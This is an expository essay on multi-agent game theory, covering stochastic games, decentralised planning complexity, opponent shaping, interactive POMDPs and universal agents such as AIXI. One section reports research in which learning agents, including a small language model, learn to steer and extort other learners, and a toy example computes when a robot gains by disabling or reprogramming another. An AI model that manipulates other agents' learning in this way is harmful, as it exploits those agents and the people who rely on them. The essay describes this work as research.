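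I don't think this shows that individuals should reason evidentially. A cooperative organism could still earn 1 more by defecting just once, since its partner's behaviour would not change. But selection depends on the average earnings of whole lineages, so it doesn't matter whether the link between partners is causal. A programmer might compare two programs in the same way if each will run in many places. The result supports a programmer's decision to write "cooperate" into both copies, but it leaves open how a single copy should reason.

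Evolutionary games also let the set of players change, because organisms are born and die, and mutation can change a strategy from one generation to the next. But nothing an organism does in an encounter can change its opponent's strategy; the loser only has fewer offspring. The rules of the encounter are fixed too, because the same payoff table applies in every generation, whatever the population has done to its surroundings.

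## Stochastic games and what their state can hold

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced *stochastic games*, in which the players' actions also affect which payoff table they face next. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) describes play as the movement of a token between nodes. Each node is a *state* of the world with its own payoff table. The players choose actions simultaneously and collect their payoffs, and then the token moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the current node and everyone's actions.

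A stochastic game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, a reward $r_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ for each player, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. In Shapley's version, the game stops with some probability after each step, which has the same effect as discounting.

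With only one player, the model is a *Markov decision process*, the basic model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the odds of each next state depend only on the current state and actions. A modeller can still represent an environment that depends on its whole history by including in the state any fact about the past that matters.

When two players have exactly opposed rewards, every state $s$ has a value $v(s)$, the amount that player 1 can secure on average and that player 2 can hold player 1 to. The values satisfy

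$$v(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[\, r(s, a_1, a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, v(s') \,\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a table with one entry for each pair of actions. Each entry is the current reward plus the discounted value of the token's next position. The operator "val" gives the value of that table as a one-shot game in which both players may randomise.

Suppose a smuggler uses one of two doors each night and a guard watches one of them. If they pick the same door, the guard seizes goods worth 1 and the smuggler has to try again the next night. If they pick different doors, the smuggler escapes and the game ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the guard's payoff in the table is $1 + 0.9v$ where the doors match and 0 where they differ. Both players should choose each door with equal probability, so $v = (1 + 0.9v)/2$, which gives $v = 10/11$, or about 0.91.

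One can also find the value by starting with a guess of 0 and repeatedly putting the latest guess into the right-hand side, which gives 0.5, then 0.725, then 0.826, and so on towards 0.91. Shapley showed that this works in every discounted game, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) credits his 1953 paper with proving that the values exist and that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Fink later proved that an equilibrium in such strategies exists for any number of players with any rewards. In all these games, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* puts it, each player chooses "simultaneously and independently", so the independence assumption of strategic games carries over.

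### Private observations

Often the players can't see the state. In a *partially observable stochastic game*, each player receives its own observation, whose probability depends on the actions and the new state, and has to base its actions on everything it has observed so far. If all players share one reward, researchers call the model a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. An example is two robots that push a box together, each with its own sensors, when talking would take time away from pushing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats "Dec-POMDP" and "partially observable stochastic game with a shared reward" as two names for the same mathematical object.

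Planning for several agents can be hard even when they share a reward and so have no conflict of interest. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), an early version of work usually cited from a 2002 journal article, proves this for the problem of deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps, where that number is smaller than the number of states. For one agent that sees the state, the problem is in P, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the description. For one agent with partial observations, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. For two or more agents with private observations, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a guessed answer in exponential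 time.

Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can exist, whether or not P equals NP. In the worst case, a solver very probably needs doubly exponential time. The number of policies illustrates the difficulty. An agent with two actions and two possible observations that acts five times has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations to plan for, so it has $2^{31}$, or about two billion, deterministic policies. Two such agents have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies.

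The proof uses the problem of deciding whether an enormous grid can be filled with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. The environment privately shows each agent one position in the grid, and each agent names a tile for its position. If the positions coincide, the tiles must match, and if the positions are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible. A mistake lowers their reward by 1. Neither agent knows what the other has seen, so they can avoid all mistakes only by agreeing in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. The positions take only a few steps to spell out in binary, so a short game can require a plan of exponential size.

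The difficulty therefore arises because the agents have separate information. It persists even if their combined observations would reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this for three agents by adding an agent that sees everything and can do nothing. Garrido-Merchán notes that one can still rewrite a Dec-POMDP exactly as a single-agent problem, but each state is then a probability distribution that covers everything the agents might privately have seen. Tracking these distributions requires knowing the game's rules, so the method suits planning better than learning from experience.

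In a Dec-POMDP, a central planner computes the policies and gives them to the agents before the first step. The state, including the box's position, does not change during this planning. The complexity result thus measures how much reasoning a model can leave out of its world by assuming that thinking takes no time.

### Disabling a robot and reprogramming it

Two robots work in a warehouse and earn 1 each per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Robot 1 can spend a step disabling robot 2. It earns only 0.5 in that step but 1.2 in every later one, because it no longer has to share the charging station. Two states are enough to describe this, "both working" and "robot 2 disabled". If robot 1 works on peacefully, its total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it attacks at once, its total is

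$$0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1.2}{1 - 0.9} = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.3.$$

Attacking is better here, and the same comparison for other discount factors shows that it pays whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/7.

A stochastic game can easily represent damage to a body. In the disabled state, robot 2's motor commands have no effect on the transitions, but its policy stays the same. If we add an engineer who sometimes repairs robot 2, returning the game to "both working", robot 2 resumes with the policy it had before, including whatever that policy prescribes for a robot that has been attacked.

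Suppose instead that robot 1 installs a new program on robot 2 that makes it hand over everything it produces. Robot 1 earns 0.5 during the installation and 2 per step afterwards, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5. But the model cannot represent the installation. The transition rule can change only the state, and player 2's policy is not part of the state, so no action by robot 1 can change that policy.

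A modeller can imitate the event with an extra state variable $c$, which is 0 before the installation and 1 after it. Let $a_2$ be the action that player 2 chooses, $g(s)$ the action that the installed program prescribes in state $s$, and $b_2$ what robot 2's motors actually do:

$$b_2 = \begin{cases} a_2 & \text{if } c = 0, \\ g(s) & \text{if } c = 1. \end{cases}$$

If the transition rule and the rewards use $b_2$ in place of $a_2$, the result is a valid stochastic game. But after the installation, player 2 keeps choosing actions that have no effect. The model describes a player who has lost the connection to a robot, whereas in the original story the robot had come to decide differently.

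With the override, the modeller must also settle questions that the story leaves open. Player 2 still has a reward function when $c = 1$, but it isn't clear whose interests that function should represent. And if the installed program can plan and learn, it is a decision-maker and can't be reduced to a fixed rule $g$. The modeller then has to list it as a third player from the start, idle until someone installs it, and do the same for every other program that robot 1 might install. Harsanyi's treatment of unknown weapons worked in a similar way.

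### Can everything go into the state?

A defender of stochastic games can reply that the override doesn't go far enough. The state could include the complete memory $m_i$ of every robot, and the transition rule could run whatever program is stored there. Reprogramming would then be an ordinary change of state, and so would a corrupted file, a half-finished installation or a processor that slows down as it heats up.

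As a claim about description, this is right. A computer with a finite memory and a definite rule for what happens next fits into a state and a transition rule. But robot $i$'s motor command is now fixed by its memory and its latest sensor reading, both of which belong to the state, so we can write it as $f_i(s, m)$. Put these commands into the transition rule, and the actions disappear:

$$P\big(s', m' \mid s, m, f_1(s,m), \ldots, f_n(s,m)\big) = Q(s', m' \mid s, m).$$

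The resulting model is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state by itself. As a game, it gives every player only one action in every state. Each player therefore has only one policy, which is trivially a best response, and the only combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium. We can still calculate what robot 1 will earn, but not whether it would do better to leave robot 2 alone, because the model contains no second option to compare. Giving player 2 an action of its own as well wouldn't help, since robot 2 would then have two controllers and the transition rule would need a variable like $c$ to decide between them.

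One way to restore a choice is to let each player write its robot's initial memory contents and then do nothing more. This is a strategic game whose strategies are programs, and it has best responses and equilibria in the usual sense. But the players are programmers outside the warehouse, and nothing that happens inside it can rewrite them. Orseau and Ring's agent on a tape has the same structure, since its starting program is the only part clearly separate from the world.

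How much this matters depends on what the model is for. An engineer who wants to predict whether one program will take over the warehouse can simulate the Markov chain and needs no players. Someone who wants to know what a robot should do, or which arrangements are stable when everyone pursues their own interest, needs something that can vary while the rest of the world stays fixed. That can be a whole robot, a control program, or only the choice of a program, but in a stochastic game it is always outside the state.

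### When the other players learn

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have made part of this move for a practical reason. Standard single-agent algorithms suit an agent's personal environment only while the other players' policies stay fixed. If the others are learning too, an agent that has spent a thousand games estimating the reward for cooperation has averaged over policies its opponents no longer use. Its own behaviour also influences how those policies change, because the others learn from it. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the common claim that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process a "structural analogy", which holds only while the opponents' policies stay fixed.

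A learning algorithm is itself a rule that maps histories to actions, so the agent's personal environment is still well defined over a whole training run. But standard algorithms assume that each new game starts in the same environment as the last one, and this assumption fails.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the damage. Take payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose that both players care about their average payoff per round in a very long game. Player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ if player 2 cooperated in the previous round and with probability $q$ if player 2 defected. Player 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Since each player gets 2 when the other cooperates, plus 1 when it defects itself, the averages are

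$$V_1 = 2y + 1 - x, \qquad V_2 = 2x + 1 - y, \qquad \text{where } x = q + (p - q)y.$$

A *naive learner* changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff, assuming the other player's policy stays fixed. If all three probabilities start at 1/2, player 1's payoff falls at a rate of 0.5 as either $p$ or $q$ rises, so player 1 lowers both. Player 2's payoff changes at the rate $2(p - q) - 1 = -1$ as $y$ rises, so player 2 lowers $y$, and both players move towards defection.

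*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own updates so as to steer the other player's learning. The method that started this line of work is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented at a conference in 2018. A LOLA learner with policy parameters $\theta_1$ asks how well it will do *after* its opponent's next naive learning step, and how its own parameters affect that step. Its update is proportional to

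$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's step. The first term is the naive update. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much player 1 gains when player 2 changes, and the mixed derivative measures how player 1's policy alters the direction of that change.

In the example, player 1 gains 2 for each unit by which $y$ rises. Raising $p$ increases player 2's marginal gain from cooperating by twice as much, and raising $q$ reduces it by twice as much. The second term is therefore $+4\eta$ for $p$ and $-4\eta$ for $q$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for $p$ and −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 for $q$. Player 1 learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which leads towards *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.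 In a single round the second term would be zero, because nothing player 1 does can make player 2 gain by cooperating.

Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for permanent mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA pairs behaved like tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for the naive pairs. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive one −1.54. A naive learner facing either kind would have done better by switching to LOLA.

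One weakness of LOLA is that its update uses the opponent's parameters, which a player in a stochastic game does not observe. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour, in a grid world called the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent each get a point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that had to infer them.

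The other weakness is that LOLA treats its opponent as a naive learner. When two LOLA learners meet, each therefore models the other incorrectly, a problem that *COLA* (2022) calls inconsistency. A learner could assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but then the opponent might assume the same about it, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tried one step of this and found no benefit, as the more sophisticated learner scored −1.17 against ordinary LOLA and lowered its opponent's score to −1.14.

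### Co-players as part of the state

Later methods treat the whole training process as one long game, called a *meta-game*, in which each step is an entire ordinary game or a batch of them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) builds on a version in which the state contains every player's policy parameters and the transition rule contains the co-players' learning rules. As long as those rules are fixed, the result is a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Here the co-players do become part of the state, but they are no longer players, because only the agent that does the shaping still has choices to make.

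That agent uses its position to exploit the others. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found that agents trained this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to *extort* naive learners, by making cooperation the better option for them but keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate across 32 random seeds, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. A learning-aware agent adapts by observing how others learn over many games. Other learning-aware agents don't visibly learn on that timescale, so in a group made up only of them the environment is non-stationary again.

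The same pattern appeared when the agents were neural networks that learned from samples of play, and again in CleanUp-lite, a game where two agents collect apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each would prefer the other to clean the river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods.

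Agents can learn to cooperate without separate naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, networks that read the whole record of a game so far, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's opponents were other learning agents, and half were fixed policies drawn at random. Nobody told the agents which kind they were facing. On average over ten seeds, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the experimenters revealed the opponent's identity or removed the fixed policies, the agents ended in mutual defection.

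To find out why, Weis and colleagues studied the process in steps. They first trained an agent only against random fixed policies, and it learned to infer its opponent's policy and adapt to it within a single game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Two such extorters became cooperative when trained against each other. The frozen agent adapted to its opponents although its parameters never changed, which illustrates why "policy" and "learning" are hard to separate.

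Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, can shape its opponent's behaviour. Two copies that trained independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma converged to mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1. In the shaping runs, one model updated its parameters after every 20-round game, while the other updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. Over five seeds, the model that updated less often steered the other into outcomes that the slower learner could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies. In games where both models had more to gain from coordinating, shaping raised both their payoffs.

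The state in their formal model includes the parameters and prompts of all the models, but the shaper sees only the actions. Recent work has generally moved towards limiting what the shaper sees in this way. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program discover the learning rule. They trained the rule over lifetimes of 100 matches, initially with 40 per cent of the weight on matches against copies of itself, 40 per cent on naive learners and the rest on opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The finished rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and record of play. It still had the highest average score in tournaments over four repeated games and the Coin Game, even though some rivals could read their opponents' policies. The training still relied on privileged access, however, because it used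 the opponents' policies to calculate scores.

These are all small two-player games, and the results depend heavily on which other agents are in the training pool. Still, they show that one agent can substantially change another's policy using only the channels in the model. An extorted learner changes through its own learning rule, in response to ordinary observations, and that rule is as well protected as any policy in a stochastic game. Robot 2 has no such protection when robot 1 installs a new program on it.

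### Models of other agents inside the state

An agent might want to influence more about an opponent than its parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) derives LOLA as a special case of a more general rule, in which the agent differentiates through any internal state that the opponent updates smoothly, including beliefs. Planning researchers had put beliefs into the state much earlier. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) proposed the *interactive POMDP*, which describes the world from the point of view of one agent, $i$, that is uncertain about both its surroundings and another agent, $j$.

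An ordinary agent with partial observations keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state of the physical world, and it must treat any other agents as noise in the transition rule. In an interactive POMDP, the state is a pair $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a model of the other agent, $j$. The model may be crude, for example that $j$ picks actions at random. It may also be an *intentional* model, which consists of $j$'s beliefs, preferences, and ways of acting and observing, together with the assumption that $j$ acts rationally given these. An intentional model is the same idea as a type in Harsanyi's games.

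Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi noticed that a state of this kind would allow actions that change $m_j$ directly. They ruled these out with a "model non-manipulability assumption", because they thought direct "mind control" would violate agents' autonomy. Agent $i$ can change what $j$ believes only by changing something that $j$ then observes. A companion assumption says that $i$ can't observe $j$'s model directly either. They do allow an agent to affect another's eyesight or hearing, by counting the relevant factors as part of the physical state. So an agent can act directly on another's body but not on its mind, the same distinction that caused trouble in the robot example.

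After $i$ has taken action $a_i$ and received observation $o_i$, its new belief is

$$b'(s', m_j') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,\, m_j} b(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \Pr(m_j' \mid m_j, a_i, a_j, s').$$

From left to right, agent $i$ starts with its old belief, solves each model of $j$ to predict what $j$ did, works out how both actions changed the physical world, and weights each possibility by how likely it makes $o_i$. The last factor accounts for how $j$'s beliefs change. Agent $i$ considers every observation that $j$ might have received in the new state, updates $j$'s beliefs as $j$ would, and adds up the probabilities of the observations that lead to $m_j'$.

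If $j$ is also modelling $i$, then $m_j$ contains beliefs about $i$, which may contain beliefs about $j$, and so on without end. An agent with infinitely nested beliefs can't compute its update exactly and can only approach it in the limit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the hierarchy from the bottom and stop at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and in general a level-$l$ agent has beliefs about models up to level $l-1$. With at most $M$ models per level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary planning problems. With ten models per level, a level-3 agent has to solve about a thousand, each of them PSPACE-hard if the horizon is finite.

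Approximations help only partly. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full belief at each level with a sample of possibilities, which makes beliefs manageable but does not reduce the number of possible policies.

The cut-off has a cost besides computing time. A level-2 agent that meets a level-3 agent can't represent what it is facing and may predict it badly. Removing the cut-off would mean giving $i$ a complete model of $j$'s model of $i$, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to the halting problem, the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. (Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, get round this obstacle.)

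### Two listeners and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the model with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10, and opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100. An agent can also listen, which has a payoff of −1 and lets it hear a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. With one step left, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other. At 90 per cent, the expected payoff of opening the door is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl makes the agent 85 per cent sure, and two growls from the same side make it about 97 per cent sure.

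In the two-agent version, both agents face the same doors. If either opens one, the tiger moves behind a random door before the next step, and earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Each agent therefore wants to know whether the other has opened a door. A listening agent hears a creak or silence, which indicates what the other did with 90 per cent accuracy.

Suppose that $i$ is at level 1, has no idea where the tiger is, and knows that $j$ has no idea either. Agent $i$ listens. It solves $j$'s problem and concludes that $j$ will listen too. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ hears a growl from the left with probability 0.85 and becomes 85 per cent sure of "left", and with probability 0.15 it hears a growl from the right and becomes only 15 per cent sure of "left". Before taking its own observation into account, $i$ thus gives probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the combination "tiger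 on the left, and $j$ thinks so", and 0.075 to "tiger on the left, but $j$ thinks it is on the right". The figures for a tiger on the right are the mirror image. Then $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak. It multiplies the left-hand cases by 0.85 and the right-hand cases by 0.15, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1:

| Tiger | $j$'s probability for "left" | Before $i$'s observation | After it |
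|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent $i$ is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, as it would be if it were alone. Its probability that $j$ leans towards "left" has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.745. The agents have not communicated, but $i$ has learned something about $j$ because both were listening to the same tiger.

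Modelling $j$ helps when more than one step remains. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the level-1 agent with one that treats $j$ as noise and always expects it to listen with probability 0.8 and to open each door with probability 0.1. With one step to go, the two do equally well. With two steps, the level-1 agent does better because it knows that $j$ will behave differently as the end approaches. With three, it also benefits from tracking $j$'s beliefs. In one case, $i$ began with no information about what $j$ believed, then listened and heard a growl from the left and nothing else. It could then predict with 96.6 per cent confidence that $j$ would listen next, so it could rely much more on the tiger staying where it was.

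The state in this example contains the tiger and $j$'s belief about the tiger. At higher levels it also contains $j$'s belief about $i$, but the $i$ in that belief is a simplified agent that reasons at a lower level than the actual $i$. The state does not include the $i$ that performs the update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention that processor speed and memory could affect how an agent behaves, but leave these details to later work. Agent $i$ can therefore solve any number of planning problems between one growl and the next without the state changing.

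## Universal learning agents that play against each other

The agents in an interactive POMDP nest their beliefs to a fixed level, so each can represent only opponents that reason less deeply than it does. Theorists of *universal artificial intelligence* instead began by defining an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a program could generate. They only later worked out what happens when two such agents meet.

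### AIXI and the worlds it cannot consider

Marcus Hutter proposed this agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts with a list of every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. To predict the next percept, AIXI averages over the whole list:

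$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave it high probability. AIXI then computes the expected discounted reward of every possible plan under $\xi$ and takes the first action of the best one. Alexei treats his video game the same way, except that AIXI's candidates include every computable game.

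The predictive half of AIXI, called *Solomonoff induction*, learns quickly. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if a predictor that knows the true source of the data makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus some multiple of $\sqrt{E}$. This guarantee holds only if the true source is on the list of sources that Solomonoff induction considers.

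A world that contains another AIXI is not on the list, because AIXI's choices are not lower semicomputable. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to it. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to it but may rise and fall along the way, so nobody can tell when they have settled. Both conditions are weaker than computability. AIXI's average $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and is therefore on AIXI's own list, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that no amount of estimating the values of two equally good actions will establish that they are exactly equal, and that AIXI may therefore take either. A version that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that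 it is still not lower semicomputable.

More powerful machines don't close the gap. Suppose we give every program an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers some question no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. The list of environments grows, but Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the programs on the longer list still can't compute the best predictor for it, even with their oracle. A stronger oracle leads to the same problem again. AIXI is therefore separate from its world in a further sense, because computing it takes a more powerful machine than computing any environment it can consider.

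### The general multi-player game

Leike and colleagues and, later, Wyeth and colleagues put several learning agents into one very general game. The game is a function $\sigma$ that takes the joint history $h_{<t}$ and everyone's actions $a_t$, and returns the probability $\sigma(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ of each possible list $e_t$ of percepts, one per player. The probability of a joint history is

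$$\sigma^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \Big[ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_k^i \mid h_{<k}^i) \Big]\, \sigma(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

The inner product multiplies the players' action probabilities, as in every model so far. Since $\sigma$ may depend on the entire past, stochastic games and repeated games are special cases.

Player $i$'s personal environment, which Wyeth and colleagues call its "subjective environment", gives the probability of $i$'s next percept after everything $i$ has done and seen. It is a ratio of two sums over everything hidden from player $i$:

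$$\sigma_i(e_t^i \mid h_{<t}^i, a_t^i) = \frac{\sum_{\text{hidden}} \Pr(\text{history up to and including } e_t)}{\sum_{\text{hidden}} \Pr(\text{history up to and including } a_t)}.$$

Every term in both sums contains the factor $\prod_{k \le t} \pi_i(a_k^i \mid h_{<k}^i)$, which depends only on player $i$'s own record. That record is the same in every term, so the factor cancels. The other players' policies do not cancel, because their records differ from term to term. Player $i$'s environment therefore depends on the other players' policies but not on its own.

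For example, suppose player 2 plays tit-for-tat but does the opposite by mistake one time in ten. Player 1 will then see cooperation in the next round with probability 0.9 after cooperating and 0.1 after defecting. If player 1 switches to a policy that defects more often, it will see more defection, but these two probabilities stay the same. The cancellation expresses the assumption that the players choose independently, so it no longer describes what would happen if player 2 runs a copy of player 1's program, because rewriting the program changes both policies.

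### Learning to play an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds best to what the others actually do, but the definition doesn't cover how players come to know this. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) showed in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* how players can learn it in infinitely repeated games, in which they face the same payoff table in every round and see each other's moves. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. No player needs to know the others' payoffs or assume the others are rational.

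Beliefs are compatible with the truth if they contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to what the other players are really doing. The probability can be tiny. Let $\mu$ be the true process that generates the moves, and let $w$ be the weight a player gives it at the start. The player's average over all hypotheses includes $w$ times the prediction of $\mu$, so the probability $\xi$ that it gives to any sequence of moves is at least $w$ times the true one. Taking logarithms gives

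$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} \log_2 \frac{\mu(x_k \mid x_{<k})}{\xi(x_k \mid x_{<k})} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

The left-hand side measures how much worse the player has predicted than someone who knew the truth. With $w$ equal to one in a million, this shortfall never exceeds 20 bits, however long the game lasts, so the player can't keep predicting badly forever. Once all players predict well, their best responses to their beliefs are also nearly best responses to each other.

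Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategy $g_k$ cooperates until round $k$ and defects from then on, but if anyone defects earlier, it immediately switches to permanent defection, a punishment game theorists call a *grim trigger*. The set also includes $g_\infty$, which never defects first.

Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each player gives probability $w$ to $g_\infty$, nearly all the rest to $g_{10}$, and a small probability to every other strategy in the set. After eight rounds of cooperation, a player that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 3 + 9 = 12. A player that cooperates until the other defects gets 20 if its opponent is using $g_\infty$. Against $g_{10}$ it gets 2, then 0, then 1 per round, for a discounted total of 10.1.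 On average it gets $10.1 + 9.9w$, so defecting in round 9 is better when $w$ is below about 0.19.

If both players have $w = 0.1$, they both defect in round 9, one round before either expected the other to. Each had given that event only a small probability, but this is enough for them to correctly predict permanent defection from then on. If both have $w = 0.4$, they cooperate through round 10, and each becomes nearly certain that the other will never defect first. Both outcomes are equilibria. More importantly, a player's best response is always some $g_k$, whatever its beliefs about the set, so rational players choose from the same strategies they were considering.

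Leike and colleagues note that this property fails as soon as we add tit-for-tat to the set. A player that has defected once against an opponent that is probably playing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate twice in a row, which ends the retaliation. Tit-for-tat would answer the retaliation with another defection, and a grim trigger would never cooperate again, so the best response lies outside the enlarged set.

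### The grain of truth problem

The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from that class. Adding a missing best response to the class doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the larger class changes the opponent's beliefs and therefore the opponent's best response, which may also be missing. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it doesn't work either, because it is uncountable and no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

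For two decades most of the results were negative. In papers from 1997 and 2005, which Wyeth and colleagues summarise, John Nachbar proved that four reasonable conditions cannot all hold in repeated games like matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 if the sides match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. The first condition is that the players learn to predict each other. The second is that they always have an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class of strategies. The third is that the class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions. The fourth is that every strategy that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions the original takes with noticeable probability.

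The conflict is easiest to see if player 1 has a deterministic strategy. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy gives player 2 a strategy that wins every round. If player 1 learned to predict player 2 and acted on its predictions, it would match player 2's choices and win. Since it never wins, it either fails to learn or fails to respond to what it has learned.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2012, first published in 2001) proves a result that doesn't depend on the players being Bayesian. It replaces the money in matching pennies with treats. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream; if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake; and if the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

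Suppose that after ten rounds B predicts that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are then worth exactly the same to her. Her payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, and ten rounds allow only finitely many predictions, so an exact tie has probability zero. B therefore picks one side for certain, and so does A. To predict well, each must be almost sure of the other's move. But whichever sides they choose, the loser would do better to switch, so in every round at least one of them must have predicted badly.

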